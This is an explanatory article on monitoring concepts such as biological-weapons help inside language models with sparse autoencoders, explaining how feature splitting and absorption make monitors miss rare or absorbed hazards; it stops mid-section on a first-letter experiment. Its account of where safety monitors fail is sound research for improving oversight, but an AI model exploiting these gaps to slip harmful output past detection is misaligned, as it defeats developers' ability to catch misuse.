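# Choosing how broad or narrow a concept to monitor inside an AI model, given feature splitting and absorption

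## Reading concepts from a model's internal activity

Concept monitoring is a safety technique in which a developer watches a language model's internal activity for signs of a chosen subject, such as biological weapons, while the model processes a conversation. If the signs are strong enough, the monitor raises an alarm, and the developer can block the answer or send the conversation to a more careful check. One source of these signs is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small extra network that breaks the model's activity into thousands or millions of units, each of which can be labelled. Some units are much broader than others. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes units found in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for immunology, one for developing biological weapons, and one that responded to drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and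 abuse. The developer has to choose which unit, or combination of units, should trigger the alarm.

### Activations and neurons

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of the model computes lists of numbers, called activations, for each token. In a transformer, the design behind current chatbots, every layer takes input from a shared list called the residual stream and adds its output to it. By the middle of the model, the residual stream holds the sum of the earlier layers' outputs, so it is a sensible place to look for what a conversation is about.

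Early inspections found that a neuron, meaning a single number inside a layer, does not reliably stand for one concept. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, pointed to a neuron in an image model that responds both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. They also found a neuron in their own small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. An alarm on such a neuron would be useless because it would not show which of these was present.

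Their suggested cause was superposition. On this view, a model represents more features (properties of the input) than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, a particular combination of many neurons. The directions interfere with each other a little, but the model can usually tell the features apart because only a few are present at once. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still classes superposition as a hypothesis, and *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) cites Nick Cammarata's argument that many supposedly mixed neurons in fact detect one coherent pattern. SAEs grew out of the superposition hypothesis as a method for finding the proposed directions.

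### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE trains on activations that researchers have collected from a finished model. Its encoder turns the activation vector $x$ into one number per latent, a latent being one unit of the SAE. Its decoder then tries to rebuild $x$ from those numbers. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, latent $i$ computes

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

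where $w_i$ and $b_i$ are learned weights and a learned offset, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The latent is active, or "fires", when $f_i(x)$ is above zero. Each latent also has a decoder direction $d_i$, and the decoder adds these directions up in proportion to how active the latents are:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The full set of directions is the dictionary, and its size is the number of latents. Training adjusts the weights, offsets and directions so that the following loss is small on average:

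$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The sum is the sparsity penalty, which increases with latent activity and is weighted by $\lambda$, so that the SAE represents each token with few latents. The factor $\|d_i\|$ is the length of the direction. Without this factor, the SAE could reduce the penalty to almost zero by making every activity tiny and every direction long.

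A made-up case with two activations and three latents shows how the terms trade off. Suppose that a text about biology gives the activations (3, 0), a text about weapons gives (0, 4), and a text about biological weapons gives (3, 4). The dictionary has a biology direction (1, 0), a weapons direction (0, 1) and a biological-weapons direction (0.6, 0.8), all of length 1. Let $b_{\text{dec}}$ be zero and $\lambda$ be 0.1. Here are some ways to rebuild (3, 4):

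| Latents used | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology at 3 | (3, 0) | 16 | 0.3 | 16.3 |
| Biology at 3, weapons at 4 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Biological weapons at 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Training favours the bottom row. An encoder with weights (1, −1), (−2, 1) and (2, 1.5) and offsets 0, 0 and −7 produces that row. On (3, 4), the three sums are −1, −2 and 5. ReLU turns them into 0, 0 and 5, and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). The same encoder gives 3, 0, 0 on the plain biology text and 0, 4, 0 on the plain weapons text, as desired.

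But the biology latent is zero on the biological-weapons text, although the text plainly involves biology, because the third direction already contains the biology part. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) warn against treating an inactive latent as proof that the information is absent. They also note that the loss rewards only reconstruction and sparsity. Because the loss doesn't refer to human concepts, researchers have to check afterwards whether a latent matches one.

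Newer SAEs often drop this penalty. Some learn a firing threshold for each latent, and others keep a fixed number of latents active per token. Researchers compare the sparsity of SAEs by L0, the average number of latents active per input, where a lower L0 means a sparser code.

The numbers are much larger for a real model. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. That is a good result for so few active latents, but up to 35% of the variance can remain unexplained. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens.

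### How a latent gets its name

A newly trained latent is identified only by an index number. To name it, researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages on which the latent is most active, and look for what they have in common. When there are millions of latents, a language model has to do most of this reading and write the descriptions.

Templeton and colleagues tested the labels of four straightforward latents by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade roughly 1,000 activations of each on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the latent cleanly identifies the text). The text matched the label when a latent was strongly active, but less reliably when it was weakly active. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge latent was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks.

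This kind of check starts from texts on which the latent fired, so it cannot find texts on which the latent should have fired but didn't. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, note that the top passages for a "harmful requests" latent may all be harmful requests, yet the latent may still miss many others. To measure the problem, they took a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. For each latent, they had a language model write ten new passages resembling the ones that activated it, and counted how often the latent fired on them. Of 1,347 latents whose labels had scored well, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer.

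Tian and colleagues also ran a blind comparison, because bad imitations could have produced the same result. Human raters called 79% of the passages that failed to activate a latent "indistinguishable" from the originals, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate it, so the misses look genuine. About 94% of well-labelled latents passed the test, which is somewhat reassuring. However, the test excluded nearly four fifths of the sampled latents because they either fired too rarely or did not fire on shortened passages. A latent for a specialised hazard could easily fire too rarely to be included.

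### From activity to alarm

To use a latent as a detector, a monitor needs a threshold $\tau$ and raises an alarm when the latent's activity exceeds it. Since a conversation has many tokens, the monitor also needs a rule for combining the activity across them, such as taking the average or the maximum. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, argue for the maximum on long inputs, because averaging dilutes the signal from a short harmful passage in a long harmless text.

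Three numbers describe how well a detector works. Recall is the share of true cases that it catches. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases on which it fires. Precision is the share of its alarms that are true cases, and it depends heavily on how rare true cases are. Suppose there are 10 dangerous conversations among 10,000 harmless ones, and a detector catches 8 of the 10 and fires on 1% of the rest. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is only about 7%, because it raises 100 false alarms along with the 8 real ones. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% at the same recall would raise precision to 44%. Developers do use rates this low. In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the classifiers' thresholds were calibrated to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

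Raising $\tau$ usually reduces false alarms but lowers recall, and lowering it does the opposite. But if a latent is exactly zero on a dangerous conversation, as the biology latent was in the worked example, no threshold can separate that conversation from harmless ones where the latent is also zero.

Instead of using a dictionary, a developer can train a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects one concept directly from the activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced probes as a way to study what each layer of a network contains. A probe computes $\sigma(w \cdot x + b)$, where $x$ is the activations and $\sigma$ maps the result to between 0 and 1. It learns $w$ and $b$ from examples labeled positive or negative by people or other models. An SAE's encoder does nearly the same arithmetic, but it trains without labels,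 so the loss and the dictionary size determine how broad or narrow its latents are. With a probe, whoever labels the examples decides how broad the concept is meant to be. Probes are already in practical use, and work by Kramár and colleagues informed detectors for cyber-attack misuse that Google deployed in Gemini.

### Which description should set off the alarm?

The running example is a latent that Anthropic labelled "Developing biological weapons", from the 34-million-latent dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. The passages Templeton and colleagues published for it are fragments of general discussion about disease agents as weapons. They wrote in 2024 that they hoped developers might one day use features like this to detect when a model is helping with such weapons and stop it. They also warned readers not to infer too much, because their work "does not show that any features are actually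 useful for safety", only that many seemed plausibly useful.

The caution was justified, and the reasons matter to anyone building a monitor. The text used to train the dictionaries contained no conversations in Claude's chat format. Templeton and colleagues left open which latents must be active or inactive for Claude to give advice on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also observed that latents often respond both to abstract discussion of a subject and to concrete instances of it. They found this encouraging because a dictionary trained only on discussion of a danger might still detect actual instances. But it could also cause false alarms, since a latent that fires on a dangerous request may fire just as readily on a history essay.

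*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) includes written instructions for a classifier of biological harm. The classifier should flag a conversation that links biological agents to deliberate harm or gives usable guidance for an attack, even under a hypothetical or academic framing. It should not flag a conversation that discusses biology for medical, educational, historical, policy or defensive purposes and gives no attack guidance. Under this definition, a detector for biology would flag far too much, and a detector for biological weapons would still flag historians and arms-control analysts. A detector for a single step in making such weapons would miss questions about other steps.

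These descriptions form a rough hierarchy. A narrower concept is the child of a broader one, its parent, when every case of the child is also a case of the parent. Algebra is a child of mathematics, and biological weapons are a child of biology. "Pathogen enhancement steps" is also a child of biology, but it is a child of biological weapons only if the label is limited to work intended for a weapon, since legitimate research might involve some of the same steps. One conversation can therefore be a case of biology, of biological weapons and of one particular step, so whoever designs a monitor has to choose one or more of these descriptions for it to detect.

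Two properties of SAEs complicate the choice of how broad a concept to monitor. In feature splitting, several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace one latent from a smaller dictionary. In feature absorption, a parent latent does not activate on some cases of its concept because a child latent carries the parent's direction in those cases. If every concept had one dependable latent, a developer would only have to decide how many false alarms to accept in order to catch more true cases.

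## How features split as the dictionary grows

Bricken and colleagues named feature splitting in 2023, after training dictionaries of several sizes on the same layer of a small language model. Their clearest case is base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. In the dictionary of 512 latents, a single latent seemed to fire on every token of base64 text. In the dictionary of 4,096, three latents covered roughly the same text. The dictionary of 16,384 had many more base64 latents.

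Two of the three latents were easy to label, since one fired mostly on letters and the other mostly on digits. The third followed no obvious rule. The researchers noticed that a fragment it responded to strongly decodes to six spaces in a row. They then decoded its top passages and found ordinary text, which they did not find in the top passages of the other two. So the model distinguished base64 that encodes readable text from other base64, which the researchers had not expected.

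A base64 monitor needs one latent from the smallest dictionary but all three from the middle dictionary. A developer who picked only one of the three would miss a large part of the base64 text. Reading that latent's top passages would not reveal the mistake, because the top passages for each of the three are base64 strings.

Latents that come from a split can also differ in how they affect the model's output. In the smallest dictionary, a latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose made the model more likely to continue with words like "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem". In the largest of the three dictionaries, a version for machine-learning text made "dataset" and "classifier" more likely, while one for abstract algebra and topology did the same for "quotient" and "subgroup". Bricken and colleagues linked latents in different dictionaries when their activity overlapped enough.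 They found that latents merged as well as split, so a narrow latent could be linked to several broader ones.

Templeton and colleagues saw the same thing in a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. A "San Francisco" latent in the dictionary of 1 million latents became two in the dictionary of 4 million and eleven in the dictionary of 34 million. The new latents pointed in similar directions, and each covered something more specific. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of latents about earthquakes nearby, which the smallest dictionary did not. A bigger dictionary therefore refines the concepts in a smaller one and adds concepts that it lacked. A developer who wants to monitor a narrow hazard may first need to check whether the dictionary has a latent for it at all.

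### How common a concept must be

Templeton and colleagues investigated which concepts get their own latent. They chose 100 to 200 concepts with unambiguous single-word names in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables). They counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the SAE's training data and checked whether each dictionary had a matching latent. The dictionaries almost always had one for elements that appeared often in the text, but not for elements that appeared rarely.

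In all three dictionaries, the chance of finding a latent for a concept rose along an S-shaped curve as the concept became more common. It passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one over the number of live (not dead) latents. The 1-million dictionary had about 1 million live latents, the 4-million dictionary about 2.7 million, and the 34-million dictionary about 12 million. A concept that appeared a little less than once in 12 million tokens had an even chance of having its own latent in the largest dictionary. The 34-million dictionary was eight times the size of the 4-million one, but so many of the added latents were dead that it reached concepts only about four times rarer.

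There is a simple reason to expect this preference for common concepts. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, consider features that are either present or absent. If a feature has no latent, the SAE pays a reconstruction error of 1 every time the feature appears. If it has one, the SAE pays only the sparsity penalty $\lambda$. A latent for a feature that appears on a fraction $p$ of tokens therefore lowers the average loss by

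$$p\,(1 - \lambda)$$

and an SAE with $N$ latents does best by spending them on the $N$ most common features. The danger of a subject doesn't enter into it.

A concept that appears once in a billion tokens is more than 80 times rarer than one the 34-million dictionary has an even chance of representing. Templeton and colleagues estimate that a dictionary would need on the order of a billion live latents to represent it uniquely. If 65% of latents were again dead, the dictionary would need nearly 3 billion in total. It would also need more training data. If learning a concept took 1,000 occurrences (an illustrative figure), the SAE would need activations from a trillion tokens.

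Training a complete dictionary is probably impractical. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were "orders of magnitude short" of finding all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and that finding them all, across every layer, would take much more computing power than training the model did.

A model can know about something even when the dictionary has no latent for it. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, and could name tens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in the 34-million-latent dictionary. To search for each borough, they gave the model a prompt ending in its name, took the five most active latents on the last token, had Claude 3 Sonnet describe them, and asked a person whether any description specifically picked out that borough. This method would have missed a borough latent that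 ranked sixth, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap between what the model knows and what the researchers found in the dictionary.

Journalists, historians and novelists write about biological weapons, so it isn't surprising that the 34-million dictionary has a latent for developing them. Far fewer people write about a particular laboratory step, so the dictionary may have no latent for it even if the model learned the step well from a small specialist literature. A developer who searches the labels and finds nothing therefore has little evidence that the model doesn't know the step.

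The information may still be present in a combination of latents. Templeton and colleagues give the example of one latent for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York state, which together would identify New York City. A monitor could likewise require a latent for a hazardous subject and a latent for laboratory procedures to fire together. This would detect a rare concept using two common ones, but it would also flag any other input that activates both.

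The frequency rule is only a rough guide here. Templeton and colleagues measured it on single words, but people can describe a hazardous activity in many ways without using a fixed name, so its frequency is hard to count. They also could not tell whether frequency in the SAE's training text or in the model's own training text matters, because the two were very similar. If the SAE's text matters, a developer can make a subject such as biology artificially common by adding more text about it to the SAE's training data.

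Experiments with artificial data, where the researchers know the true features, show the same bias. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes work by Korznikov and colleagues, who generated activations from 3,200 known directions and trained dictionaries with 3,200 latents. When some directions were much more common than others, two widely used kinds of SAE explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, almost all of them among the most common. The best kind of SAE in that test recovered 43%. These percentages won't carry over to a language model, because the directions were random and unrelated, with no parents or children among them. But the results show that an SAE can reconstruct activations well while missing most of the rare features.

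### Choosing a dictionary for safety concepts

If reconstruction error is a poor guide, a developer needs another way to find a dictionary with detailed safety latents. Labelling every latent in every candidate dictionary would take a great deal of work. In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) propose a test that needs no labels, which they tried on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model.

They prepared 10,000 pairs of queries about pornography, politics, violence and terror. Each pair contains a query about a concept and a version that a language model rewrote to remove the concept while changing as little else as possible. For every latent, they calculated the share of pairs in which it fires on the original query but not on the rewritten one. This share should be high for a latent that responds to the concept and low for one that responds to the grammar or the general topic. They scored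 each SAE by how many of its latents had a share above a quarter, and also by the average share over all latents.

To check the first score, Weng and colleagues labelled the safety latents in each SAE and counted them. The SAEs read either the residual stream or the output of the MLP, the block of neurons inside a layer, and they differed in how many latents could be active per token:

| Where the SAE reads | Active latents per token | Reconstruction error | Latents above a quarter | Safety latents after labelling |
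|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP output | 20 | 0.0346 | 130 | 366 |
| MLP output | 200 | 0.0191 | 406 | 1,160 |
| Residual stream | 200 | 0.0858 | 120 | 505 |
| MLP output | 500 | 0.0125 | 215 | 775 |
| MLP output | 1,000 | 0.0061 | 25 | 264 |
| MLP output | 2,000 | 0.0004 | 3 | 0 |

Among the SAEs on the MLP output, reconstruction keeps improving as more latents are active. The number of safety latents peaks at 200 and then falls to zero, so a developer who chose by reconstruction error would have picked the worst SAE in the table. Weng and colleagues think this happens because safety subjects are a small part of what the model represents, so as the code becomes less sparse, the latents spread over more common subjects and fewer remain for the dangerous ones.

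The score that doesn't require full labelling ranked the same SAE first as full labelling did. This agreement is useful, but some of it was built in, because the researchers also used query pairs of this kind to decide which latents to label. The top-ranked SAE also had the least accurate labels. The activity predicted from its labels had an average correlation of 0.29 with the real activity, compared with 0.37 for the SAE with 20 active latents.

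The main limitation for choosing a concept's breadth is that every dictionary had 20,480 latents. *Safe-SAIL* is a method for choosing an SAE's sparsity and location, and Weng and colleagues did not use it to compare dictionary sizes. There is no obvious reason the same query pairs couldn't rank dictionaries of different sizes. But a high count of safety latents would only show that a dictionary draws fine distinctions, not what share of harmful conversations a monitor built on those latents would catch.

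### What the extra latents contain

Comparing labels shows only roughly what a bigger dictionary has gained. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) developed a more direct method, SAE stitching, in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured the effect on reconstruction. They used eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, and two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

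Leask and colleagues classify a latent from the larger SAE by adding it to the smaller one and measuring the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent supplies information that the smaller SAE was missing, and they call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had latents for this information and now adds it twice, so they call it a reconstruction latent. A reconstruction latent can still be useful if the researchers remove the overlapping latents from the smaller SAE at the same time.

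Testing every combination would take far too long, so they sorted latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that point the same way and 0 for directions at right angles. For GPT-2, a latent counted as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. By this rule, 657 of the latents in the 1,536-latent dictionary were novel compared with the 768-latent one. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches in the smaller dictionary have a similarity of only about 0.3. On text where this latent fires, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other text, while the larger SAE's was only 0.29 higher. The smaller dictionary was failing to represent some of the information in that text, which is a different fault from describing it too broadly.

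The reconstruction latents included ordinary cases of splitting, in which one latent from the small dictionary corresponded to two more specific ones. But some latents in the larger dictionary closely resembled several latents in the smaller one. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. A small dictionary might have six latents, for red, green, blue, circle, square and triangle, so it needs two active latents to describe a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination, and describe a blue square with just one. The code is sparser, but it captures no more information than before, and the dictionary may no longer have a latent for blue.

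The biological-weapons latent in the worked example earlier was a fused latent of this kind, and it lowered the penalty. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows that the saving is general. Suppose an SAE rebuilds a token as $a\,d_1 + b\,d_2$, where both directions have length 1. The two latents have a total activity of $a + b$. A new latent that points straight at the sum needs an activity of

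$$\|a\,d_1 + b\,d_2\| < a + b$$

unless the two directions are identical. For a blue square with perpendicular directions and both latents at 1, the total falls from 2 to about 1.41. So if the SAE has a latent to spare, it can always reduce the penalty by giving a combination its own latent. Taken to the limit, this leads to a dictionary with one latent for each data point, or more exactly one for each direction in which data points lie from a central point. Real SAEs have limited encoders and far fewer latents than data points, so they stop well short of this. But nothing in the loss tells them to stop at a level that people would find natural.

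Leask and colleagues tested whether real latents are combinations by training a second SAE, which they called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. It broke each of the 49,152 latents in a GPT-2 dictionary into about four meta-latents, drawn from a set of 2,304. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity, and words beginning with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system broke down into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems, and Californian cities.

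Such lists are easy to read too much into, so the researchers tested them. They showed a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they belonged to. The model chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-latents also closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of about the same size, and replacing their directions with those of the ordinary latents made the reconstruction only slightly worse. Many narrow latents in the large dictionary therefore seem to be built from broader concepts that a small dictionary already has. But the breakdown is far from complete, since the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions.

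A larger dictionary adds missing concepts, refines old ones and fuses separate ones, and a developer can't tell from the size alone which of these has happened for a given hazard. A new latent labelled "bioweapons in fiction" might be a real subdivision that helps the monitor ignore novels, or it might be a fusion of "bioweapons" and "fiction" that the SAE created because the two often occur together.

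### Whether the narrow latents are the real ones

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an SAE with no limit on its dictionary size would find an ideal set of features, and that narrow latents are closer to this set than broad ones. They suggested that many of these features sit in tight clusters, and that a small dictionary covers each cluster with one latent that is a bit too general.

The best evidence for the conjecture is that the narrow latents often make sense in detail. The latents for "the" in machine-learning text and in algebra text predict different next words, so the distinction is useful to the model. The conjecture also explained some odd results, such as latents in small dictionaries that fire on every word beginning with a separate "P" token. In larger dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found many latents for that token, which fire in different contexts and affect the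 output differently.

If they are right, a broad hazard is a family of narrower features, and a monitor should watch all the dangerous ones. It could raise an alarm when any of them fires and leave out harmless features, such as a latent for arms-control history. Enlarging the dictionary would make the list of dangerous features more complete. The main risk would be missing one, and the frequency rule suggests that the rarest are the most likely to be missing.

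The results on fused latents count against a simple version of this view, since "Einstein" doesn't look like an indivisible feature if it breaks down into science, fame and Germany. Dorrell's argument also counts against it, because the loss rewards splitting both broad latents and their narrower children, whether or not the model draws those distinctions. For the same reason, Dorrell warns against concluding from splitting that a model has no broad concepts.

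Some splits don't seem to mean anything. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences about two people, where the correct answer is one of their names. The model tracks which person the sentence mentions first, a fact with only two possible values. SAEs trained on this task repeatedly split it into ten or more latents, which fired on small, mostly separate groups of sentences with nothing obvious in common.

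Overfitting, where an SAE learns accidents of its training examples, can't be the whole explanation for the splitting. SAEs trained from different random starting points or on different data produced latents that were more alike than chance would predict. The researchers also built a toy dataset of two round clouds of points. An SAE with enough randomly placed latents reached a lower loss than the ideal SAE with one latent per cloud, even with unlimited data. Because those latents were placed at random, any label for one of them would be made up.

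### A continuous region

The splits might also come from dividing something continuous. A model could represent a quantity as a position on a curve or surface, which researchers call a feature manifold. An SAE can only add up straight directions, so it needs many latents to represent the curve, each covering one stretch. Michaud and colleagues saw this when they trained SAEs on points from a circle. With 4 latents, each covered a long arc. With 8 and then 24, the arcs became shorter and the loss kept falling slightly, although the circle has no separate parts to discover.

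*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) gives an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which tracks the number of characters so far in a line of text. The paper reports ten latents for character count, with two active at a time for most counts. As the count grows, one latent fades while the next rises. Together they trace a curve in six dimensions, and no single latent stands for a natural category of line length.

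This could waste many latents. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case in which the most common feature is a manifold and every other feature is either present or absent. When the loss on the manifold fell slowly enough with each added latent, an SAE with 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features, because nearly all the other latents went to covering the manifold more finely. In that situation, a developer could train a much larger dictionary and get very few new rare concepts.

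It is an open question whether real SAEs behave this way. Michaud and colleagues found that SAEs stopped adding latents early when the points on a toy manifold also varied in distance from the centre, and they think real features might have that shape. Most of the evidence for neat curves also comes from simple quantities. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* covers four tasks in Gemma and Qwen models: bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers. Latents covered a one-dimensional curve when the model could read the quantity from the token itself. When the model had to combine information across the text or work out a meaning, the representation had more dimensions or no clear shape. How close a conversation comes to helping with a weapon surely depends on meaning, so findings about character counts are a weak guide to it.

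If a hazard does occupy a continuous region, the boundaries between its latents are arbitrary results of training. One latent might cover vague questions about a pathogen and its neighbour slightly more practical ones, but another SAE could divide them differently. Monitoring only the latent with the most alarming label would then give a false sense of precision. It would be better to add up the contributions of the whole group of neighbouring latents and set a threshold on the total. The dictionary wouldn't show where harmless discussion ends, so the developer would still have to decide that.

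One reading seems unlikely to be right for every concept. The character-count latents divide a curve into pieces, while the latent for "the" in algebra has a recognisable function of its own. There is not yet comparable evidence either way for hazardous subjects, and the results on fusion come from GPT-2 Small, which is tiny by current standards. A developer can guard against both possibilities by checking the neighbours of any promising latent and testing both the individual latent and the group on known cases.

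Leask and colleagues therefore recommend trying dictionaries of several sizes and keeping the one that suits the task. This is sensible advice for a monitor if the developer has labelled conversations on which to compare the dictionaries. But Leask and colleagues acknowledge that their methods cannot determine which size a particular task needs, and they did not test dictionaries nearly as large as the one for Claude 3 Sonnet, which has 34 million latents.

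## How specific features absorb general ones

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named feature absorption, the failure that kept the biology latent from firing in the earlier worked example. They traced it to the pressure for sparsity and found it in every language-model SAE they tested.

### Why the parent latent falls silent

Suppose the parent concept has direction $p$ and the child concept has direction $c$, both of length 1 and at right angles. Every case of the child is also a case of the parent, so when the SAE receives an input that involves either concept, the input contains either $p$ alone or $p + c$.

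Suppose the SAE has two latents for the pair. In the arrangement a person would expect, one points along $p$ and the other along $c$, and both fire at 1 on the input $p + c$, for a summed activity of 2. But the second latent could instead point along $p + c$ and, as with the blue square, rebuild the same input with an activity of only $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The parent latent would then have to stay silent on that input, or the decoder would add $p$ twice. An encoder with weights $p - c$ does this, because it gives 1 on the parent alone and $1 - 1 = 0$ on the parent with the child. Both arrangements reconstruct perfectly, so the sparsity penalty favours the second arrangement, which has the lower summed activity.

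An SAE needs an extra latent to represent blue squares with a single latent, because it still needs separate latents for blue and square to represent blue circles and red squares. But a child concept never appears without its parent, so the SAE doesn't need a latent for the child alone and can use that latent to represent the sum of parent and child. Absorption can therefore happen even in a dictionary with exactly one latent per feature.

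Chanin and colleagues also proved that the loss falls steadily on the way to full absorption. They describe the degree of absorption by a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1. The parent's encoder weights are $p - \delta c$, and the child's decoder direction is $c + \delta p$. On the input $p + c$, the parent latent fires at $1 - \delta$ and the child latent at 1, so the decoder returns

$$(1-\delta)\,p + (c + \delta p) = p + c$$

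for any $\delta$. If a fraction $q$ of inputs contain both features and a fraction $r$ contain only the parent, the average activity is $q(2 - \delta) + r$. This keeps falling until $\delta$ reaches 1, as long as the child ever appears.

The proof leaves out the length of the decoder directions, although $c + \delta p$ gets longer as $\delta$ grows. With the length factor that Templeton and colleagues include in their loss, the penalty on $p + c$ becomes $(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$. This still falls steadily, from 2 at $\delta = 0$ to about 1.41 at $\delta = 1$, so the conclusion holds, but with a smaller reduction.

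Dorrell derived a more general version by asking which dictionaries can't be improved by any small change. In such a dictionary, no latent is active only when another is active, unless the two have the same direction. A labrador latent that fires only when a dog latent fires breaks this rule at any other angle. Absorption fixes this by turning the dog latent into one for dogs other than labradors. Dorrell therefore treats absorption as a form of feature splitting in which one of the pieces is "everything else".

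Training may also get stuck in absorption patterns. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proves that hierarchies of concepts produce these patterns as partial minima, points where adjusting the encoder alone or the decoder alone cannot lower the loss. In its example, one latent fires on border collies and another on the three remaining dog breeds.

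### A dictionary for four known features

Chanin and colleagues tested the argument on artificial data. They gave four features perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space. Feature 0 was present on 25% of inputs and each of the others on 5%, always at strength 1. They trained an SAE with four latents on 100 million inputs. When the features appeared independently, the SAE learned one clean latent for each.

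They then made a single change, allowing feature 1 to appear only alongside feature 0, though still on 5% of inputs. The latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 took on a mixture of both features' directions. The other two latents still tracked only their own features.

By the calculation above, this lowers the pair's average activity only slightly, from 0.30 to about 0.27 per input, but the parent latent misses a fifth of its cases.

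*Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, a LessWrong post that uses the same set-up, gives the latents' activities and also tries looser relations between parent and child:

| Relation between the features | Parent latent, parent alone | Parent latent, both present | Child latent, both present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child never appears without parent | 0.99 | 0 | 1.42 |
| Same, but the parent's strength varies | 1.14 | 0.20 | 1.37 |
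| 5% of the child's appearances are without the parent | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.07 |
| Same, with a penalty four times stronger | 0.98 | 0 | 1.40 |

The 1.42 in the top row is the square root of 2 from the derivation, give or take a little training error.

In the second row, the parent latent still fires when both features are present, but weakly. The child latent adds the parent and child features in a fixed ratio, so the parent latent supplies whatever part of the parent feature is missing. When the parent's strength dropped to 0.75, nothing was missing and the parent latent switched off completely. Chanin and colleagues call the weak firing partial absorption. An alarm with a threshold of 0.5 would miss these weak activations.

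The last two rows matter for monitoring hazards because real concepts, such as "pathogen enhancement steps" and biological weapons, rarely form a strict parent-child pair. When the child could appear alone, the parent latent still fired, but more weakly. The stronger penalty brought back full absorption. A loose hierarchy therefore gives a monitor some protection, but how much depends on the strength of the penalty used in training, which the monitor's designer may not have chosen.

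Replacing the penalty with a fixed number of active latents does not prevent absorption. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on 12 artificial features, allowing an average of two active latents per input, and absorption still occurred between parent and child features. When one latent represents both features, the SAE can use the other active latent for something else, which improves the reconstruction.

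Absorption depends on a mismatch between encoder and decoder. The parent's encoder subtracts the child but its decoder direction does not, while the child's decoder direction includes the parent but its encoder does not. Forcing the encoder and decoder to share weights prevents this mismatch, and the LessWrong post reports that doing so eliminated absorption in the toy model. However, the follow-up *Broken Latents* reports that SAEs with shared weights still seemed to show absorption on Gemma 2 2B, and that sharing weights fails even on toy data when the SAE has fewer latents than there are features. SAEs for real models probably do have too few latents, given how many concepts Templeton and colleagues found missing from theirs.

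### A latent for words that start with S

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a language model using the first letter of a word, because nobody could dispute which words start with a given letter. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few examples of naming a word's first letter, followed by a new word, and recorded the residual stream at that word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on 80% of the words and tested it on the rest. They also identified the SAE latent whose encoder weights were closest in direction to the probe.

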